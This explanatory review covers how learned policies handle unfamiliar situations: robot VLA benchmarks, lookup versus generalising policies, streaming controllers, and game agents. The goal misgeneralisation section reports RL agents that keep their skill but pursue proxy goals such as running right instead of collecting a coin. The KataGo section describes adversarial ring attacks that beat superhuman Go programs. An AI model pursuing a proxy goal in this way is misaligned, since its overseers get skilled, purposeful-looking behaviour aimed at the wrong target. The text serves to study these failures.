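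Most of the improvement came from the corrected runs, though some of it may be due to having more training data. On the cylinder task, guidance added a further 7 successes in 75 runs, which could be chance, but success rose on all three tasks. On a real robot picking up a yellow cube, guidance raised success from 50% to 92% over 50 trials.

### More environments or more demonstrations

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, which raised its total success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. The tests used the same kinds of change as the training, but the gains were uneven. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

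*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how performance in new places and with new objects depends on the variety of the demonstrations. Let X be the number of training environments and Y the gap between the policy's score and a perfect score. The results roughly followed a power law:

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

Here β and α are constants fitted to the data, with α negative because the gap shrinks as X grows. If α were −0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the gap. The same kind of relationship held for the number of objects. But when the environments and objects stayed the same, adding demonstrations produced no clear power law. A team that can record another thousand demonstrations would therefore probably gain more by recording them in new kitchens than in the old one.

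The fit used only six data points and assumed that the gap can shrink to zero. It may not hold for much larger numbers of environments.

### Video streaming on unfamiliar networks

The same experimental design works for controllers outside robotics. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and chooses the picture quality of each. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video stalls. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) compared three learned controllers for this task with two designed by engineers. The learned controllers had trained on recordings of network speed, called traces, from five 3G datasets.

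The scores below rise with picture quality and fall with stalls and sudden changes in quality.

| Controller | Average on five familiar 3G datasets | New 4G | New 5G | New Wi-Fi | New 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (learned) | 1.584 | 2.291 | 1.179 | 1.767 | −0.465 |
| Merina (learned) | 1.572 | 2.242 | 1.583 | 1.623 | −0.224 |
| PaMoE (learned) | 1.573 | 1.698 | 1.051 | 1.139 | −0.130 |
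| RobustMPC (engineered) | 1.368 | 2.766 | 3.808 | 2.156 | −0.592 |
| FDASH (engineered) | 1.342 | −3.823 | 4.026 | −13.481 | −4.983 |

A learned controller came first on all five familiar datasets but on only one of the four new ones, which also came from a 3G network. The three learned controllers scored almost the same on the familiar networks, so testing only on those would not have shown how much their scores differed on 4G or Wi-Fi. Engineered rules were not always safer than learned controllers. FDASH, which uses such rules, was the best controller on 5G but by far the worst on Wi-Fi.

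He and Liu then had a language model write rules for choosing among the five controllers based on recent network conditions. When the model had measurements from only the 3G training data, its rules averaged 1.427 across all nine datasets, worse than always using RobustMPC (1.664). For each new network, the model received measurements from 16 recorded sessions and revised the rules. The system adopted a revision only if simulations showed an overall improvement and no loss of more than 0.01 on any network it already served. These revisions raised the average to 1.794, close to the 1.861 from using the best controller for each dataset. This approach needs data from the new network, so it shortens the period of poor performance but does not prevent it.

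### Changes that the experimenters chose

All these tests measure how often a policy fails after a particular change, but not how often that change happens in use. In terms of the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, each test estimates f_new for one kind of novelty but not ν.

How often each kind of change occurs in use can determine which policy is better. In LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeds in 78.4% of camera tests and ΔWAM in 60.9%, but in starting-pose tests π0.5 succeeds in 73.6% and ΔWAM in 96.2%. If a robot met only these two kinds of change, π0.5 would do better when more than about 56% of them involved the camera. LIBERO-Plus has 1,599 camera tests and 1,550 starting-pose tests, but those counts reflect the benchmark's design, and a warehouse where people often knock the camera could have a very different mix.

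Experimenters also choose how large each change is. Tilting a camera by 10° and dimming a lamp can't be measured on a common scale, so a finding that camera changes are "harder" depends partly on how far the experimenters moved the camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) warns that the categories differ in difficulty and make-up, so comparing them does not establish what causes the failures. Even tests with the same name can differ. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that LIBERO-PRO contains two position tests, only one of which counts towards its leaderboard.

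*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 22 kinds of change to the starting conditions and 20 that happen partway through a task, but it does not vary how heavy or slippery objects are. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) does not present its LIBERO-PRO results as evidence that a policy will work in new environments, because the changed tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks.

The scores also measure only whether the robot completed the task. A robot that stopped and asked for help would score zero, just like one that knocked the bottle off the table.

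## Experiments with robots: whether policies retrieve demonstrations or generalise

Zhou and colleagues' robots seemed to be replaying a demonstration when they reached for a bottle that was no longer there. If so, the policy was retrieving its actions, as a lookup policy does. A policy that generalises would combine what it learned from many demonstrations into a movement that suits the new situation. Both kinds of policy succeed when the object is where it was in training, so researchers have to move the object to tell the policies apart.

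Suppose a robot has learned to grasp a cup at positions 10 cm apart, and someone puts the cup halfway between two of them. A policy that generalises should reach for the middle, while one that retrieves demonstrations should reach for one of the two training positions and miss by 5 cm. If the cup is 5 cm beyond the outermost training position, the policy that generalises should reach further than any demonstration did, though perhaps less accurately, while the one that retrieves should stop at the outermost position.

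### Thirty demonstrations with a cup

He and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on a real robot arm. They recorded 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They trained a diffusion policy, which starts from a random movement and removes the noise in steps. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

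| Test | Expected if the policy generalises |
|---|---|
| Cup placed between training positions | Movements between the demonstrated ones |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some blending, with worse performance in the middle |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Performance that worsens with distance |
| Extra objects, new shadows, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's view | Worse performance with stronger distractions, and erratic movements for the cat and dog |

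If the policy retrieves, its movement should match one of the demonstrations in every test. He and colleagues measured this with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

Here τ^(r) is the robot's movement, τ^(1) and τ^(2) are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and s is the average distance between matching points on two movements. If the two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the robot stays 0.5 cm from the closer one, the score is 0.95. A movement halfway between the demonstrations scores 0.5.

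The policy repeated a demonstration almost exactly in all four kinds of test. When the cup was between training positions, the robot followed the movement demonstrated for one of the surrounding positions. When the images were very unfamiliar, it tended to repeat one or two particular demonstrations. Kang and colleagues' image networks also had a default output, but it was often close to an average of the training answers, while the robot's was a complete demonstrated movement.

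The score measures copying rather than success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the copied movements were the right ones. In the test with the cat and dog, the pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view and the cup stayed in a training position, so the wrist camera could still have provided useful information. The policy chose the correct demonstration in five of the seven tests with distractions.

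A policy that copies demonstrations can still produce a full path that nobody demonstrated. It outputs a short action chunk, then takes a new observation before choosing the next one, so a robot that has drifted can switch to a chunk from another demonstration.

### Why a diffusion policy might copy

There is a mathematical reason to expect copying. During training, the computer adds noise to the demonstrated actions and the network learns to remove it. With a finite number of demonstrations, this problem has an exact solution, which a computer can calculate without a network. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, build a robot policy this way. Leaving out some extra smoothing, it moves a noisy action a towards a weighted average of the stored actions, with weights

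$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-G\hat a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert z-\hat z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here âᵢ is a stored action, ẑᵢ describes the observation that went with it, and z describes the present observation. σ is the amount of noise left, and G scales the stored actions to match. The width h sets how different two observations can be and still count as similar.

This is a softmax lookup with an added term for the distance between actions. As σ falls to zero, that term gives nearly all the weight to a single stored action, so the policy outputs a copy of it. A network that solved its training problem perfectly would also copy stored actions. Mishra and Manchester explain that networks produce new actions because they only approximate the exact solution, for example by smoothing over sharp changes.

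He and colleagues found that their kind of policy had to nearly memorise its training demonstrations before it worked. In a separate training run, they held out a third of the demonstrations. The error on those began rising after about 650 training steps, which is usually a sign to stop training, but the policy still could not accurately reproduce the movements it had trained on.

Other kinds of network trained on the same small dataset can blend the demonstrated movements instead of copying them. A later version of the paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), compares the diffusion policy with two others. ACT, a transformer network that predicts action chunks, blended movements but coped badly with unfamiliar images. GR00T, a VLA already trained on a large amount of other data, also blended movements and was more robust. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe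 GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a mixture of blending and memorisation.

### Replacing the network with a table

If a policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, called the Action Lookup Table (ALT). They trained a small network to turn each moment of a demonstration into a code, so that two altered copies of the same moment get similar codes and different moments get different ones. ALT stores these codes with the actions that followed. To act, it encodes the present moment, finds the most similar stored code, and replays the actions stored with it.

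With the cup in its training positions, both ALT and the diffusion policy succeeded in every attempt, while a lookup that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63.3%. ALT took about 0.009 seconds to choose an action and used 45.5 MB of storage, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. ALT can also raise an alarm when no stored code is similar enough.

These success rates come only from positions that were in memory, where a lookup has an almost perfect match, so they don't measure how often ALT would grasp a cup somewhere new. He and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used small datasets.

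### A nearest-neighbour policy on LIBERO

In 2021 experiments by Pari and colleagues, a robot opened cabinet doors using a nearest-neighbour policy called VINN. Grachev and colleagues tested how well the same idea works on LIBERO, the benchmark on which most recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) are scored. They stored every second frame from 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 frames. Their policy compares the present situation with these frames by image, robot pose, instruction, time elapsed and recent history. It then blends the actions from the 13 closest frames, taking at most one frame from each demonstration.

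The policy needed no training on the tasks, although its image features came from a network that had learned to classify photographs. Grachev and colleagues compared it with nine public VLAs on LIBERO and on 420 of the changed tasks in LIBERO-Plus:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 91.7% | 82.4% | 9.3 |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | 14.9 |
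| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% | 14.6 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% | 23.1 |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 71.4% | 24.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% | 30.0 |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% | 29.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | 54.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | 64.8 |

The k-NN policy had the smallest drop and beat seven of the nine VLAs on LIBERO-Plus. Some of the VLAs may have been at a disadvantage. Grachev and colleagues used the public versions as released, and π0 and SmolVLA scored lower than their developers had reported.

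The lookup depended heavily on having many demonstrations. With a tenth of them, about four per task, its success rate fell from 91.7% to 77.4% on LIBERO overall and from 81.4% to 48.6% on the tasks with several stages. Replacing the image features with raw pixels lowered the overall rate to 57.2%. When the policy did not use the instruction, success in the Goal suite fell to 8.8%, much as it had for Lian and colleagues' VLA trained without instructions.

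Using only the single closest moment lowered the overall rate to 78.6%. So the k-NN policy does retrieve, but part of its success comes from blending several demonstrations, which is a limited kind of generalisation. The version with one neighbour corresponds to He and colleagues' stricter hypothesis that a policy replays one demonstration at a time.

A VLA usually has a backbone, which processes the images and instruction, and an action head, which turns the result into movements. Grachev and colleagues also tested each VLA's backbone with a simple lookup in place of the action head. On LIBERO-Plus, the lookup beat the complete model for four of the nine VLAs. With π0-FAST's backbone it succeeded in 74.0% of tests, compared with 25.7% for π0-FAST itself, so that model's action head was apparently failing to use information the backbone provided. But with the backbone of π0.5, the strongest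 VLA, the lookup succeeded in only 65.7% of tests, compared with 85.5% for the full model, so it could not reproduce everything that model was doing.

Finally, they compared the VLA's action chunk at each moment in a run with the lookup's answer, a weighted average of the chunks from the eight nearest demonstrated moments. R², which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across eight VLAs. It was 0.78 for human demonstrations kept out of the lookup's memory, so five of the eight VLAs matched the lookup more closely than those demonstrations did.

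### What a matching score leaves open

A lookup that matches a policy's score doesn't prove that the policy is a lookup. The two could succeed in different tests, or succeed in the same tests for different reasons. Breaking down the LIBERO-Plus results by type of change shows that the k-NN policy and π0.5 have different strengths:

| What changed | k-NN | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 73% | 68% |
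| Starting pose | 58% | 78% |
| Wording | 98% | 92% |
| Lighting | 92% | 100% |
| Background | 97% | 93% |
| Image quality | 92% | 83% |
| Layout | 67% | 83% |

Each figure comes from 60 tests, so gaps of less than about 10 to 15 points could be chance. The two largest gaps, both in favour of π0.5, are for starting pose and layout, where the robot is most likely to need a movement that differs from the demonstrations. The k-NN policy did best where the scene or instruction changed but the right movement stayed much the same.

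The policy's movements could also be close to the lookup's because both approximate the same ideal movement. People don't repeat a movement exactly, so each demonstration is the ideal movement plus some random variation. If this variation has a variance of 1, the average of eight demonstrations has a variance of 1/8, because the variations partly cancel out. Another person's demonstration would differ from that average by 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 in expected squared distance, while a policy that had learned the ideal movement perfectly would differ by 1/8. By this measure, the policy would be nine times closer to the lookup's answer than the person would, without looking anything up.

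To tell retrieval from generalisation, researchers need situations where copying the nearest demonstration's movement would fail. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO-Plus has few of these, because most of its changes don't alter the solution, and they propose testing new object positions next. LIBERO-PRO already moves objects further, and several VLAs failed almost completely on it, as a policy that retrieves demonstrations would be expected to. But a policy that generalises badly could also fail this often, so the best evidence of retrieval is where the arm goes when it fails, such as to the object's old position.

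### Where copying the nearest case fails

Retrieval works well when an action can be slightly off and still succeed. Suppose objects can be anywhere in a 40 cm square, and a grasp works if it is within 2 cm of the right position in each direction. About 100 evenly spaced demonstrations would be enough, since each covers a square 4 cm wide. If the robot instead has to insert a part to within 2 mm, it would need about 10,000. Allowing the part to rotate would require many more.

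Mishra and Manchester compared policies on simulated tasks where each policy receives the objects' exact positions. The smoothed lookup in the table is their policy based on the exact solution, and it can blend stored actions.

| Task | Nearest case only | Smoothed lookup | Convolutional diffusion network | Transformer diffusion network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2% | 29% | 96% | 100% |
| Square | 14% | 80% | 93% | 89% |
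| Transport | 1% | 59% | 82% | 84% |
| ToolHang | 7% | 20% | 30% | 87% |

In ToolHang, which requires a precise insertion, copying the nearest case succeeded in 7% of attempts, the convolutional network in only 30% and the transformer network in 87%. The transformer can't have been relying on the same simple lookup. Blending also narrowed the gap considerably on Square and Transport. Mishra and Manchester suggest that their lookup did badly on Can because the object's starting position varies more there than in other tasks, which leaves more space between stored cases.

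A stored action can also fail because something it relied on is missing. Mishra and Manchester tested their lookup on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target, using only demonstrations from a simulator. It succeeded in 72% of 25 runs. In some of the failures, the robot tried to push the block against a wall that existed in the simulator but not on the real table, so a demonstration can be unsuitable even when its block position nearly matches the real one.

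*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a way to adapt retrieved actions. For each retrieved neighbour, a network takes the stored situation, the action taken there and the difference between that situation and the present one, and outputs an adjusted action. The policy then combines the adjusted actions from all the neighbours. If a cup is 3 cm to the left of where it was in a stored case, the network can learn to shift the reach accordingly. A policy like this both retrieves demonstrations and generalises from them.

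### Plausible actions in unfamiliar states

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) investigated why some learned policies do better than others on precise tasks. They trained two kinds of policy using the same network designs. Flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, refine a random movement over several steps, while regression policies predict the movement in one step. Across 28 benchmarks, the two usually performed about equally, but flow policies did better on a few tasks that needed high precision.

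On the tool-hanging task, the best flow policies succeeded in 68% to 86% of attempts, depending on the network design, and the best regression policies in 40% to 68%. Both did far better than the 7% that Mishra and Manchester measured for copying the nearest case, though the two teams ran separate tests.

The flow and regression policies were about equally accurate on demonstrations kept out of training, so accuracy could not explain the difference. Pan and colleagues therefore slightly disturbed the demonstrated movements to put the robot in states the expert had not visited. They found that flow policies were better at producing plausible actions for unfamiliar observations, which they call manifold adherence.

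To measure this, they calculated the off-manifold error, which is how much of the policy's action cannot be produced by combining the expert's actions in nearby states. Suppose the nearby expert actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where the numbers are movements along three axes. A predicted action of (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) has an off-manifold error of 0.1, because combining the expert actions can produce (0.5, 0.7, 0) but no movement along the third axis. The predicted action is nearly a combination of the two expert actions, though it is not close to either one.

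Pan and colleagues suspect that staying within combinations of the expert's actions helps a policy because some errors do more harm than others. When a robot pushes a peg into a hole, for example, pushing slightly too slowly does little harm, but moving slightly sideways can jam the peg. If the expert never moves sideways near the hole, a policy that stays within combinations of the expert's actions there won't move sideways either. They have not proved this explanation, and they don't know why refining an action in steps keeps a policy closer to those combinations.

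Manifold adherence alone does not show whether a policy generalises. A lookup with one neighbour has no off-manifold error, because it exactly copies the expert's action from a nearby state. It still fails at precise tasks, because the right action in that state can be wrong in the current one. The learned policies' much higher success rates are therefore better evidence of generalisation than their adherence is.

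Other results from Pan and colleagues fit the idea that policies memorise one action for each observation. In the block-pushing task, they put the robot where going left or right around the block was equally good, and repeated samples from the flow policy all went to the same side. A small set of demonstrations rarely contains different actions for nearly identical observations, so a network can learn a single action for each observation and switch abruptly from one action to another. A policy could therefore copy the demonstrated actions at the observations it trained on and do something else in between.

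### How much data it takes

He and colleagues trained diffusion models to draw points along the outline of a star and showed how the amount of data can change a network's behaviour. A large network trained on 20 points reproduced those points and left gaps between them. The same network trained on 100,000 points filled in the whole outline.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in an artificial control task. Each observation had 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, and a correct action could fall in any of four ranges. A diffusion policy trained on 1,000 examples, each with a different observation, mostly copied its training actions when tested on those observations. A policy trained on 100,000 examples almost never copied, and its actions covered all four ranges in about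 the right proportions.

The policy trained on 1,000 examples copied less as observations moved further from the training data, but its actions were still often wrong. For 58% of the new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 sampled actions fell in any of the correct ranges. A policy can therefore stop retrieving without generalising well, which is another reason that a low similarity score like He and colleagues' would not by itself show that a policy acts correctly.

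In this task, generalisation appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but that range does not apply directly to robots. Chew Chia and colleagues also trained a policy on 370,000 examples of a simulated robot unloading boxes from a truck. When they sampled ten actions from the same state, all ten approached the same grasp, although the demonstrator used four different grasps. The examples came from at most 2,000 separate runs, and consecutive moments in a run look much alike, so the data were less varied than 370,000 independent examples would be.

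Recording fewer moments, but ten of the demonstrator's possible choices at each, worked better. With the same total number of examples, the resulting policy used three of the four grasps. This gives a robot more options when its first choice is blocked, but Chew Chia and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear once the data are dense enough.

Robot datasets are often sparse. According to He and colleagues, diffusion policies typically train on 50 to 200 demonstrations of a task. The number needed depends on how many features matter, how precise the movement must be and how much the network has already learned from other tasks. Chew Chia and colleagues leave open whether large robot models, which train on much more data, still memorise.

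The evidence from large models is mixed. GR00T's blending of movements suggests that earlier training on other data can help a policy generalise from a few new demonstrations. π0.5, which had similar training, beat the k-NN policy when the starting pose or layout changed, but it failed most of LIBERO-PRO's position tests. Its earlier training seems to have helped more with modest changes in movement than with large ones.

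## Experiments in games: wrong goals and unfamiliar positions

Large robot models such as π0.5 learn from outside data before researchers test them, so a change that looks new may resemble something in that data. An agent that learns a game from scratch has no outside data, so its designers can record every situation it trains on. They can also build an exact test situation by moving one object in a level or one stone on a board.

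### A coin in a different place

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that varied widely but always had the coin at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

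Running to the right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the data did not distinguish between them. Similarly, Lian and colleagues' robots ignored their instructions because the picture alone had usually been enough to determine what they should do.

A success rate can hide this problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. A character that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

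Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, from 0 to 20%. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agents kept going to that corner. Agents still relied on the cheese's usual location when its position varied near the corner during training, unless it varied over quite a large region.

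### Lost skill and misdirected skill

In a capability failure, an agent loses its skill in the new situation; for example, the CoinRun character dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent can reach much worse situations than an incompetent one. It may also be harder to notice, since the agent's movements look purposeful.

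Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the agent is following a rule that aims at nothing, averaged over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but, on average over the agent's paths,

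$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid maze, an agent's path to the goal's old location was about 8 million times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal as if it was not. When another agent had memorised a single route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 7%. Calculating these probabilities quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

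It can be hard to tell which goal an agent is pursuing, even when it is clearly pursuing one. The CoinRun agents might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the character ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the moment just before the wall, so the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

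An agent can also learn to pursue a means to its goal as if it were the goal. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many they already had.

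### Predicting the goal from the training

Training may not settle which of two new options an agent should choose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour more often than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Each agent trained on one goal object, or on one and then another. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that none had seen. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the tendency described above, so an agent's preference in one experiment is a poor guide to what another agent will prefer.

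The preferences were still fairly consistent within each agent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

A 1-point lead, for example, gives a probability of 73%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Features of an agent's first goal also kept some of their value after it trained on a second goal, so its behavior in a new maze did not depend only on its latest training.

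*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to reduce an agent's greatest regret across levels. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best reward possible there. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the end in 1 level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 in average reward, which training may never correct, but its greatest regret can be as high as 1. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the greatest regret cannot. In grid-based games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find a policy that minimised the greatest regret. These methods also need a level generator that can move the coin.

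*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that agents that plan by setting their own targets should learn to reject targets they cannot reach. This may prevent some misdirected behaviour but would probably not help in CoinRun, where the end of the level is easy to reach.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. In 2022, 4,096 visits were enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

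Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but it could not see the network's internal weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained again, and the new attacker learned to steer KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then capture the ring. It won most games even when KataGo searched far more than usual:

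| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that such rings are very rare in the training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups, using patterns that are nearly always right. For example, players usually judge whether a group's internal space is secure by the corners around it, but this rule can fail when the group loops back on itself.

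Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and he also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

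### Attempts to defend KataGo

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

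New attacks beat all three defences. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' retrained attacker and a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate, by KataGo-style defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Another ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
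| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack adapted to it | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack does not use a ring, so KataGo's training lacked precedents for other kinds of positions too.

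Training against a known attack was effective and took fairly little compute. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the next attacker changed the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it, and the program lost again. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The program seems to have learned many separate cases without learning the general idea behind them.

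Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. KataGo switched to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training log. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone may not remove the weakness, but they attacked earlier networks, so the win rates in the table do not apply to the new ones.

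### How often the bad positions come up

These experiments show that an opponent can reach losing positions using only legal moves, but not how often an ordinary opponent would. The attacker trained solely to beat KataGo, for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. A program's results against ordinary players are therefore weak evidence of how it will do against a deliberate attacker, and vice versa.

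Some defeats do not come from a hidden weakness. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, explains that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he followed a conventional plan for a player who starts ahead, choosing an opening that reduced the open space on the board and then protecting his lead.

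### Whether search can replace a precedent

A program that knows the rules can play out a move and check what happens, so in principle it can evaluate the move without having seen a similar position before. More search helped KataGo against one attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used eight times as many visits. It helped much less against the original ring attack. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, raised KataGo's win rate only from about 3% to 28%. With 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

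Search helps less than one might expect because it depends on the same network. The program cannot examine every continuation, so it uses the network to choose which ones to explore and to evaluate the positions where the search stops. If the network rates an endangered ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it. The error becomes obvious only when the search reaches the capture, and by then it may be too late to save the ring.

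Go programs can also fail on unfamiliar positions when no opponent is looking for their weaknesses. A famous problem from an early eighteenth-century Japanese collection contains a huge group that looks easy to capture but that the other side cannot safely take at once. Wu says that programs trained only on normal games are "basically hopeless" at it. He trained KataGo on games starting from that position, and within a week it was finding promising moves that search with the old network had not found and that he had not seen in earlier analyses.

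People can often handle rings after seeing a few examples, because they understand why the usual rule fails. This kind of reasoning could make up for a missing precedent, but searching further ahead may not if the program misjudges the positions it reaches. Search is also easier in Go than on a road, because the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board. A driving program would have to predict how other drivers will react, and those predictions could fail in the same unfamiliar situations where its policy fails.

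## Tests of language-model agents: poor memory matches and problems without a stored answer

KataGo stores its experience only in its network's weights, so nobody can tell which past games led to a particular move. Some agents built on language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, also save a readable record of each task they do. Researchers can then compare the records an agent retrieved with what it did next.

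### Retrieve, reuse, revise, store

These agents follow a loop from case-based reasoning, the field Leake and Wilson wrote about. The agent retrieves the stored tasks most similar to the new one, revises their solutions to fit, and stores the result. Suppose a clinician asks an agent how many patients received morphine in March. The agent might retrieve code it wrote to count patients on insulin in May, change the drug and the month, run the code and save it. If it failed to change the month, it would save a wrong answer, which it could retrieve the next time someone asked about morphine.

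*RoboHarness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop around robot policies without retraining them. Its memory holds successes and failures, with a diagnosis of each failure. Before a task, the system retrieves similar cases of both kinds, and a model that handles images and text compares them with the present scene. The system can then repaint an object in the camera image to look like one from a successful run, erase a distracting object, or reword the instruction. Afterwards it stores the outcome and corrects its diagnoses of similar earlier failures.

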